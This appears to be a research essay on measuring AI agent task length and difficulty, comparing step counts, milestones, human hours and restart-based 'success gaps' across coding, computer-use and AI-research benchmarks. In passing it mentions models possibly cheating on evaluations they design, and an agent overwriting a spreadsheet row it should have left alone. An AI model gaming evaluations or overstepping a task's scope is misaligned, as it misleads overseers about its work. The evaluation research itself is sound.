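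Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version to check a million lines of unreviewed code. Kelley created Zig and had long criticized Bun's code, so he is an interested party too. Sumner says that two agents reviewed every line and that he read much of the code himself, but Kelley is right that passing the tests can't show that few faults remain. However, a port only has to be as good as the program it replaces, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that occurred in the old version. The 19 regressions are a minimum, since they include only those that somebody has noticed.

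Tests also don't show how easily people can change the code later. In a forum thread also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a commenter argues that a traditional rewrite would have ended with code in normal Rust style, so the $165,000 paid for only part of the job. Sumner deliberately postponed this work. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks where Rust relaxes its memory checks, and he expects that share to fall as his team revises the program. He says the team finds the new code familiar because it resembles the old. The C compiler has no such team, and Lattner asks who will maintain software written this way. Carlini's agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, possibly because early design choices no longer suited the program. Correcting those choices could mean changing many modules at once, which is much harder to divide among agents than the original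 work was.

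## Counting agent steps in coding, computer-use and network tasks

Nobody timed people writing the C compiler or porting Bun, and doing so would probably cost far more than running the agents did. Counting an agent's steps costs much less, because the harness records every one. If harder tasks reliably took more steps, researchers could measure task length without paying people to do the tasks.

### The same tasks in 33 steps or 160

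*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted steps on 100 programming tasks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues work for Toptal, a freelance engineering network, and the benchmark is Toptal's. Engineers wrote requests for changes to codebases they knew well, along with their own solutions. The median request is 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines of code. Seven models each attempted every task five times, with up to 1,000 steps per run and partial credit for incomplete solutions.

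| Model | Average score | Median steps | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 160 | 80 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 33 | 36 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 127 | 56 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 166 | 40 min |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 137 | 100 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 160 | 51 min |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 73 | 69 min |

GPT-6 Astra took about a fifth as many steps as Claude Opus 5.5, and the difference in their scores is small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took as many steps as Opus 5.5 and scored half as high. If steps measured the length of a task, the same 100 tasks would be about five times as long for Opus 5.5 as for Astra.

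The models' steps also differ in size. Dividing run time by steps gives about 65 seconds per step for GPT-6 Astra, 30 for Opus 5.5 and 14 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although these figures are rough because the run time includes grading. Some of the difference may come from the tools, since each model had tools designed by its provider. GPT-6 Astra edited files by submitting patches, while the Claude models used a tool that replaces pieces of text. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept that differences in tools could also explain part of the gap in scores.

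Comparing runs of the same model removes these differences, but the number of steps in a run is still only weakly related to its score. The correlation was between −0.15 and +0.17, depending on the model, so steps would account for at most about 3% of the variation in scores. Two opposite effects may partly cancel out. A hard task can make an agent work longer and still score badly, while an agent that keeps testing and fixing its work on a given task may score better.

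Vrdoljak and colleagues may also have weakened the correlation by discarding and repeating runs that hit the limit on steps or output. These included 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and some were presumably long failures. They also chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so the tasks probably vary less in difficulty than those in METR's suite. Human time might have predicted scores badly here too, but nobody timed people on these tasks, so we can't compare the two measures. However, Huang and colleagues also found that turn counts did not help predict other models' pass rates after accounting for depth.

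### Errands that take a person four minutes

On a website, an agent often has to click and type much as a person does. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on 144 live websites. Its software blocked the final request that would have placed the order or sent the application. All the models used the same harness and browser tools, so differences in their results can't be due to the tools.

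People took a median of 266 seconds per task. Six of the eight models took medians of 577 to 1,734 seconds and made 37 to 63 tool calls. The other two tended to stop early. One of them, GPT-5.4, made a median of four calls and completed 6.5% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%.

METR found that agents usually finish its tasks several times faster than people. In ClawBench, even successful runs were slower than people, typically taking 5 to 18 minutes depending on the model. An agent can save a programmer hours by writing a whole file at once, but it can't combine steps this way if it must look at a page before each click. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about ten seconds per call.

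Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones. Among runs that got started, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 calls when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 45 and 74. In one task, the agent had to create a poll with four possible meeting times. Qwen 3.5 did this in 40 turns, and GPT-5.4 gave up after 47. Gemini 3 Flash used 163 turns and received the same error message in 125 of them, because it had sent a malformed command and kept changing a part that wasn't causing the error. All three models had the same task, so the extra turns reflect Gemini 3 Flash's repeated error rather than the length of the task.

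Many failures had little to do with task length, however it is measured. Zhang and colleagues read 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that eight had run into barriers designed to keep automated visitors out, and five had got stuck while logging in or signing up. The four minutes a person takes don't measure the difficulty of these barriers, which are designed to let people through.

### Hours of work on a desktop

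XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests computer use on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must claim expenses for a conference trip. It has to read the travel policy for the right account codes, find receipts in an email inbox, check them against bank records and look up an employee number in an old claim. One run of this task took 493 steps and earned 76% of the marks. A run of another task, rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, took only 202 steps but earned a lower score of 35%.

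The human times are approximate. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. They then calculated how often each model earned full marks within 500 steps:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
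| 90–137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 min | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The completion rate falls with each longer band for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three tasks in each of the two shortest bands and two in each of the next two, so its rate rises twice only because the bands contain different numbers of tasks. MiniMax M3's one increase has the same cause.

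The numbers in *OSWORLD 2.0* are too small to distinguish the collapse it describes from a gradual decline. If a model completes 19% of the tasks in the 45–90 minute band, and its success falls at the slope of 0.6 that METR found typical, it would complete about 7% of tasks four times as long, or roughly one of the 17 longest tasks. It would complete none of those 17 about 30% of the time.

Human time predicted how many steps the agents took better than it predicted how well they did. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on about a fifth of the tasks that take people under half an hour, and on none of the tasks that take people more than two hours. Longer tasks were generally harder, but many short tasks were hard too. The models' average score was below 30% on 44% of the tasks under half an hour and on 76% of those over two hours.

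### Fewer steps for the same model

One part of the OSWorld 2.0 experiment changed the number of steps without changing the model or the tasks. In the standard setting, a Claude model could take one action, such as a click, per step. In the other setting, it could carry out a group of actions before looking at the screen again.

| | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
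| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 318 | 318 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, grouped actions | 161 | 597 | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 191 | 191 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, grouped actions | 103 | 482 | 20.6% |

Grouping almost halved the number of steps, but it nearly doubled the number of actions for Opus 4.7 and multiplied it by two and a half for Opus 4.8. In the formula T/k, both T and k increased. The tasks would therefore seem shorter to a researcher counting steps and longer to one counting actions. Completion rates rose by only two to four percentage points, or a handful of tasks, which could be chance.

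Models can also do more in each step by writing code instead of using the screen. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and files on 77 of the 108 tasks, while Opus 4.7 did so on only 15. One task required a minimum score in the dinosaur game that Chrome shows when a computer is offline. GPT-5.5 passed by writing a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so it didn't have to time each jump itself, as a person would.

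Writing code doesn't always help. When GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, it edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept that row intact by working more through the program's visible interface, but it missed an approval that arrived in a chat message.

### Why computer-use horizons are short

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks and found that those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software, but growing at a similar rate. For most computer-use benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. METR warns that this can give large errors when the horizon is far from the length of the tasks in the benchmark.

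Those estimates rely on old scores. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* reported that the best systems at the time completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which took people a median of about 112 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark. If a typical task takes two minutes and the slope is still 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 13 minutes. METR's software horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, is about 12 hours, or 55 times as long. This calculation is very rough, but the gap between computer-use and software horizons seems to have persisted despite a large improvement in scores. The OSWorld 2.0 results also suggest a short computer-use horizon, since no model in the breakdown by human time completed more than 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes.

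Poor perception was probably an important cause of agents' short horizons on OSWorld in 2025. OSWorld's creators had attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page as text, so misplaced clicks can't be the whole explanation.

Newer agents seldom fail because they can't operate the screen, but they still have trouble when it changes quickly. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up drifts across a booking page. A person closes it without thinking. Claude Opus 4.7 got past it, but other agents saw the close button, decided to click it, and clicked where it had been a few seconds earlier. These misses are partly a problem of action granularity, because the agent can't adjust its movement between screenshots.

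Small actions could also shorten horizons by giving the agent more opportunities for error in each minute of human work. The grouping experiment is some evidence against this, since halving the number of steps barely changed how often the agents completed tasks. It isn't conclusive, because the agents took more individual actions when they could group them.

Computer-use tasks may also contain more hard choices per hour. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents did worst when they had to find information that the instructions left out, keep track of many items, or decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. The expense claim requires all of these. But METR's software tasks contain hard choices too, and nobody has counted the choices per hour in both kinds of work, so we can't say how much of the gap this difference explains.

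### How much work fits into one reply

A single step can also replace a lot of human work. METR estimated in 2025 that the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions and mathematics contests. A model can usually answer such a question in one reply without tools. One step could therefore do work that takes a person an hour, even though a four-minute errand on a website took dozens of steps.

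The model does much of the work in such a reply in the reasoning it writes before its answer. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested could add up far longer lists of words in one turn when they reasoned first, but counting steps gives a turn the same weight with or without reasoning. Pages of reasoning about a proof would also count the same as a click on "Next".

Task length can also grow without adding much for the agent to work out. On a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for videos at least 15 times as long. METR suspected that irrelevant footage might explain this, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions whose creators had marked the relevant parts of each video. The model's success hardly depended on the length of those parts either. METR attributes this to questions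 about long videos needing about as many steps of reasoning as questions about short ones. These figures measure the length of the video rather than a person's working time, which may be only a few minutes for an hour-long video if the person can skip through it.

### Milestones, steps and hours

A benchmark's designer can avoid the problems of agent-chosen steps by fixing the steps in advance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average about 27 checkpoints, which the agent can satisfy in any order. These counts stay the same whether an agent clicks through every menu or writes one script.

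Milestones also show progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the marks on average in OSWorld 2.0, although it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. But milestones are not independent decisions. If a model had a separate 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 milestones, it would pass all of them about once in ten million attempts. The actual completion rate is much higher because some tasks are easier than others and because models tend to pass or fail milestones together. For instance, a wrong account code could lose marks on several lines of an expense claim.

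Milestones are not comparable between benchmarks either. The network attack has one for every 37 minutes of estimated human work, while a typical OSWorld 2.0 task has one for every three and a half minutes, so an agent that completes ten milestones in each has not made equal progress. The designer determines the number of milestones by choosing where to divide the work, much as the agent determines the number of steps by choosing its actions.

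Human hours are easier to compare because an hour means the same thing in every benchmark, and they don't depend on the agent. They still depend on whom researchers time and how. METR estimated in a January note that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than 25%. That is small compared with the fivefold difference in the number of steps GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 took on the same tasks.

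An hour of desktop work and an hour of programming are not equally difficult for an agent, so human hours are the best of the three measures for tracking progress within one kind of work. Milestones are better for seeing how far an agent got on a particular task, and step counts are most useful for explaining why a run was slow or expensive.

All three can make a failed run look nearly finished. In one ClawBench task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from an online shop. After 121 recorded actions, it had put both in the basket, opened the checkout page and entered a name. The run ended while the model was typing the street address, so it never placed the order.

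## Locating the decisions that settle the outcome

Counting steps gives a choice that ruins a run the same weight as one that makes no difference. A recording can't show how the run would have gone if the agent had chosen differently. But researchers can restore the computer to an earlier state, let the agent continue from there many times and see how often it succeeds.

### The success gap

Let V(s, a) be the agent's chance of completing the task if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The success gap in that state is

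gap(s) = V(s, a*) − V(s, a′),

where a* is the best available action and a′ is a plausible alternative. The number of consequential decisions in a run is then the number of states where the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. The alternative has to be plausible because an agent with a terminal could erase its own work at any moment, which would give every step a large gap. One reasonable rule is to consider only actions that the agent takes at least 5% of the time in that state, and to compare the best action with the worst of these.

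Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to repair a fault in a program. At 37 of them the gap is below one percentage point, since it hardly matters which file the agent opens first or how it words a comment. At the other three it is 30 points:

| Step | Decision | Success after the best choice | Success after the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Which module to treat as the source of the fault | 70% | 40% |
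| 17 | Whether to change a shared function or only the code that calls it | 80% | 50% |
| 31 | Whether to change the program or a test that still fails | 90% | 60% |

The percentages rise from row to row because an agent that has chosen well so far has fewer choices left to get wrong. If it makes each choice correctly two-thirds of the time, its chance of success before step 6 is 60%.

Any threshold between one and 30 points gives a count of three, but a threshold of half a point might give 15, and a threshold of 35 points gives zero. The count is stable over that range only because this run has no medium-sized gaps. If the 40 gaps were spread evenly between zero and 30 points, a threshold of 10 would give about 27 decisions and a threshold of 20 about 13, and neither would be the right number. Small gaps can also add up. If the 37 small ones average 0.4 points, an agent that took the worse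 option every time would lose about 15 points, half as much as from one wrong choice in the table.

The count also depends on which agent finishes the run. A stronger agent might undo most of its wrong choices and succeed 97% of the time after the best choice and 92% after the alternative. With a threshold of 10 points, it would face no consequential decisions. A weak agent that succeeds only 8% of the time even after the best choice would also face none, because the gap can't be larger than 8 points. A count of zero can therefore mean that the agent nearly always recovers or that it nearly always fails.

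Measuring gaps takes a lot of computing. If the chances of success are near 50% and the agent continues n times after each option, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.5/n). Fifty continuations per option reduce it to 10 points, which is enough to detect a gap of 30 points. Doing this for two options at all 40 steps takes 4,000 continuations. To tell which gaps exceed one point, researchers would need to reduce the error to half a point, which takes 20,000 continuations per option, or 1.6 million for the whole run.

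### Finding the decisive error by reading

Reading the recording to judge where the run went wrong takes much less work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they look for the earliest decisive mistake. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 systems in which several language agents work together to answer questions, often by searching the web. People designed one of these systems, the general-purpose Magentic-One, and a program designed the rest.

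Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading one step at a time identified the mistaken step most often, but only 14.2% of the time on average, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On Magentic-One's longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy. GPT-4o was better at naming the responsible agent, which it did correctly 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log.

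The definition is also flawed because Zhang and colleagues assume that, after the correction, the later actions are adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this makes almost any mistake decisive, however harmless, as long as the task could still be completed, so the earliest decisive error would be the earliest mistake. *ReCast* (2026) avoids this by having the system itself redo the rest of the run after the corrected action.

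However, one successful rerun doesn't show that a step was decisive. In the 40-step example, an agent that picks the wrong module still succeeds 40% of the time, so a rerun might well succeed after a change to an irrelevant step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this by rerunning the agent repeatedly and measuring how far the change shifts the distribution of outcomes.

### Restarting failed runs

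In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent from many points in its failed runs. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and attempted 150 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, with at most 100 steps per run. To restore an earlier state, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. They discarded the run if any output differed from the recording, which happened about a quarter of the time.

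They let the agent continue eight times from every fifth or tenth step, then tried more points wherever its success rate had fallen sharply. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, or 15,576 across the 47 runs they studied. The average is far below 4,000 because they searched for the largest drop instead of measuring every step.

The drop in success after a step differs from the success gap. Shen and colleagues compare the agent's chance of success before and after the action it took, while the gap is the difference in the chance of success between two possible actions. In the 40-step example, choosing the wrong module lowers the chance of success from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 points, but the gap is 30 points. The drop after a wrong choice equals the gap multiplied by the agent's chance of choosing correctly, here two thirds. If the agent chose correctly only 5% of the time,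 the same mistake would cause a drop of 1.5 points, and a search for large drops would miss it.

This is a serious limitation, because agents often fail the same task every time. The Qwen agent solved 77 of the 150 problems in all eight attempts and never solved 28 of them. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 problems that the agent solved two to six times. To find a decision that an agent almost always gets wrong, researchers have to supply a better action themselves. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes one such procedure, which replaces one step of a failed run and checks whether the agent then succeeds.

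In 17 of the 47 failed runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. Shen and colleagues call these runs cliffs and the other 30 erosion. A run with three equal drops would count as erosion, because each drop would be only a third of the loss, so most failures did not necessarily result from dozens of small mistakes.

The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, and four fifths of these steps only read something. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and then focused on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in nine of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it. Searching for a file can't damage a program, so the harm must have come from what the agent concluded from the search. The agent in the hypothetical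 database job also decides which address column to trust well before it deletes anything, and counting edits would miss both decisions.

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read the failed runs and name the first mistake. Only seven of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A software engineer who read 30 of the runs did little better, naming a step in the right place for two of them. The two GPT-6 models reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

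Some of these answers may have been better than they look, because in simulations the restarting procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. But Shen and colleagues also directly measured the success rate before and after 95 of the steps that the models named, and found a drop of 20 points or more at only four. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, they could easily have missed a drop of a few points, but probably not many large ones. This is good evidence that the models rarely found a choice that mattered much to this agent.

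Shen and colleagues also used the measured curves to find a point in each of 30 failed runs where restarting seemed better than continuing. They then restarted the agent with only the remaining steps, and it succeeded in 39% of 240 attempts, compared with 26% when it continued the old run. They calculated that restarting wherever a model reported a mistake would instead lower success by three to eight points, partly because this would abandon runs that were going well.

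They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found a similar mix of cliffs and erosion. However, 58% of its continuations ran out of steps. With so few steps, an otherwise harmless detour can make the agent fail the task, so the number of consequential decisions depends on the step limit as well as the agent.

### Single decisions and whole runs

If most steps hardly matter, a small, fast model could handle them and leave the few important ones to a slower model. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well fast models make decisions. Their "System-1" models read a situation and a list of options, then return a probability for each option without first writing any text or reasoning.

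Part of the test used 3,481 steps from recorded agent runs, with 6,943 questions of seven kinds. Depending on the question, a model had to choose the next action, fill in the details of a tool call, judge a proposed action, check a step, assess progress, decide whether the task was finished, or find the cause of a failure. The two best fast models, Jev and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, answered 67.8% correctly. Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model that answered without reasoning, had the highest score in this part, 71.3%. The comparison left out the strongest reasoning models, so it doesn't show how much better a slow, careful model would do.

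Chen and colleagues did include reasoning models when they asked 78,362 questions that did not come from agent runs. The results show more clearly which kinds of decision suit a fast model:

| Kind of decision | Best fast model | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, grouping and ranking records | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Finding and matching documents | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Dialogue | 73.5% | 77.4% |
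| Knowledge and reasoning | 81.9% | 91.6% |
| Tables and other structured data | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Code | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Forecasting | 48.3% | 61.6% |

A fast model is nearly as good as any other at sorting records or finding relevant documents, but clearly worse at judging code, working with tables and making forecasts. These differences measure how hard each kind of decision is for a fast model, not how much the outcome depends on that decision. For example, choosing the relevant file is a retrieval decision, and it can settle the outcome of a whole programming task.

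Chen and colleagues also let the models act in 127 simulated environments, such as online shops, games and customer service. Models with similar accuracy on single decisions had very different success rates:

| Model | Single decisions correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 17.4% |
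| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |

The three identical scores are partly a coincidence. Jev and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B left more than 13% of the questions about agent steps unanswered, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong. But Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B answered nearly all of them. Their accuracy differed by only 3.5 points, yet Gemma-4-31B completed almost six times as many tasks as Qwen3.5-9B.

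Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate, because a wrong choice changes every situation that follows. Another possibility is that both models make mistakes on about a third of decisions, but more of Qwen3.5-9B's mistakes are on decisions that settle the outcome. The test can't distinguish these explanations, since it scores each answer against a reference label, not by its effect on the run. For some questions the label is what a person did, and a different click might have worked just as well. The environments also contain different tasks from the recorded runs, which may account for some of the difference.

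The simulated environments would be a good place to measure success gaps. The software already gives the model a list of possible actions at each step, and a simulated game is much easier to restore than a programming environment. Researchers could try each action from that step and let the model finish the task many times after each one.

### Comparing success gaps with human time

Of the practical measures, a count of large success gaps comes closest to decision depth, because it reflects what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. But depth also requires each decision to depend on earlier ones. In the database job, the agent has to decide whether to stop new orders only if the website still updates the old column. A count along one recorded run can't show this dependence, and another run of the same task might involve different decisions. Researchers would have to repeat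 the measurement on several runs and check whether a later gap disappears when they change an earlier choice.

Shah uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide responsibility between steps that affect each other. It averages the effect of changing one step over all the combinations of other steps that could also be changed. In an artificial example where two steps jointly determined the outcome, the method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect to those steps and almost none to a third. This shows that the method can work when the answer is known, but does not yet show that it can divide responsibility between the steps of a real programming run.

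The count depends on the agent, which is a problem for some uses but not others. This dependence suits someone deciding when to check a particular agent's work, who needs to know where that agent is likely to fail the task. It is a drawback for comparing models over several years, because the same task would seem to contain fewer decisions as models got better at repairing their mistakes. The count also covers only the task itself, so an action that completes the job but destroys something else the company needs would have no gap.

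None of these studies compares the number of consequential decisions in a task with the time people need for it, so they don't show whether a two-hour task usually contains more such decisions than a twenty-minute one. SWE-bench Verified would be convenient for this comparison because its problems already have rough time estimates, but only 21 of Shen and colleagues' 150 problems gave them failed runs to study. METR's timed tasks would allow a better comparison. The agent's time horizon should be close to the length of the tasks, since an agent that always succeeds or always fails has no large gaps to count.

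## Research work: equal hours, unequal success

Until somebody counts the decisions in timed tasks, we can look for tasks that take people equally long but on which agents' success rates differ widely, and AI research contains many of them. A researcher who repairs a training program can rerun it within minutes to check the repair, while one who chooses a new direction may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended research tasks to its suite. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for work that their own staff give to agents.

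### A working week of human time

METR's old task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubled every four months.

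Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and errors in them could change the trend as well as the horizons. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours on the old suite. If GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled about every four months. But if the tasks that METR rates at 40 hours would take a person only 20 hours, the doubling time between these two models would be more than nine months. METR's trend relies on many more models, so the same mistake would change it less.

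ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much such errors matter. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This supports Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that their times for long tasks were too short. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

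The doubling time is safer because an error that affects every task in the same proportion cancels out, though an error that grows with task length would still distort it. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the available data can't rule this out.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In one of the new judgment tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal repeats this rating under a headline summary that says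 no model cleared the bar.

These statements conflict only if a design must be useful to METR to meet its bar. A design could meet a minimum standard of competence and still be useless to METR, perhaps because it measures something METR already measures or because a model could cheat on it. If the bar is only that minimum standard, the designs have improved a lot in a year, but METR would still have to do the work itself.

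In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent can't run an argument to see whether it works, so it gets no warning when it judges one badly. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The suite contains too few of them to predict how fast models will improve at them.

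A lack of feedback during the task could explain these results, but so could differences in training. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, and it works best when a program can check each answer. Models have had much less of this training in designing evaluations, so an agent might do badly at that task even if an expert commented on every draft.

Stricter marking can also lower success on ordinary software tasks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. An agent may therefore easily complete an hour-long programming task if the code only has to pass the tests, but fail if a colleague has to accept the code. Task length may explain some of this difference, since a person would also need longer to meet the higher standard.

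### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published in September, used a framework from Epoch AI to sort agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents rarely did any high-level planning. The success rates therefore apply to the parts of research that people chose to hand over.

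OpenAI groups tasks by the time a person would need for them, which is an estimate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains that the November rates count tasks completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September report defined success more loosely. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the report's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, and that its charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks included 28 clear successes, 52 clear failures and 20 that nobody could classify, leaving out the 20 would give a success rate of 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work that needs judgment, because such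 work often has no agreed test of success.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar reports that agents did considerably worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar also gives rates for broader categories between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

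### Is inference code harder or just longer?

Agents fail more often at longer tasks, and changing inference code may take longer than checking a training run. A difference in success between the two therefore doesn't by itself show that inference code involves more consequential decisions.

For human time alone to explain the gap between 79% and 25% success, the inference tasks would have to take people about 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks. The log-odds of the two rates differ by 2.42, which is about four doublings of human time at METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling. OpenAI's October figures imply a flatter slope, because the log-odds fall by only 0.46 between the two-to-four-hour band and the band twice as long. At that slope, the inference tasks would have to take about 39 times as long.

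It is quite possible that the tasks differ in length by a factor of 16, since checking the graphs of a training run might take a person 15 minutes and changing inference code might take four hours. A factor of 39 is less likely but can't be excluded. Comparing different kinds of work within a single length band would settle the matter. If agents succeeded in 79% of two-to-four-hour tasks that involved monitoring runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, length could explain very little of the gap.

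Even then, feedback would not obviously explain the gap. Launching a run fits that explanation fairly well, since a wrong setting may cause no visible trouble for hours, while somebody who misreads a graph can look at it again. Inference code doesn't fit, because a programmer can usually measure its speed and compare its output with the old version's straight away. If feedback explained the gap, inference code ought to be one of the easier kinds of work, yet it has the lowest of these rates. Perhaps agents know too little about OpenAI's internal systems, or perhaps code that serves millions of people has to meet a higher standard than a research script.

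Answering technical questions is also an awkward case, because agents did it well even though no program can check most answers. A question may be short, the answer may be somewhere in the company's documents, and the person who asked can often tell whether the answer makes sense. A quick check by a person is still feedback, although it takes some of that person's time.

### Nine minutes, 16 minutes or two hours

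In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam, an author and investor, argues that records like these contradict the usual reading of METR's chart. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart that the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the chart covers only one period. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own data to account for vague or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

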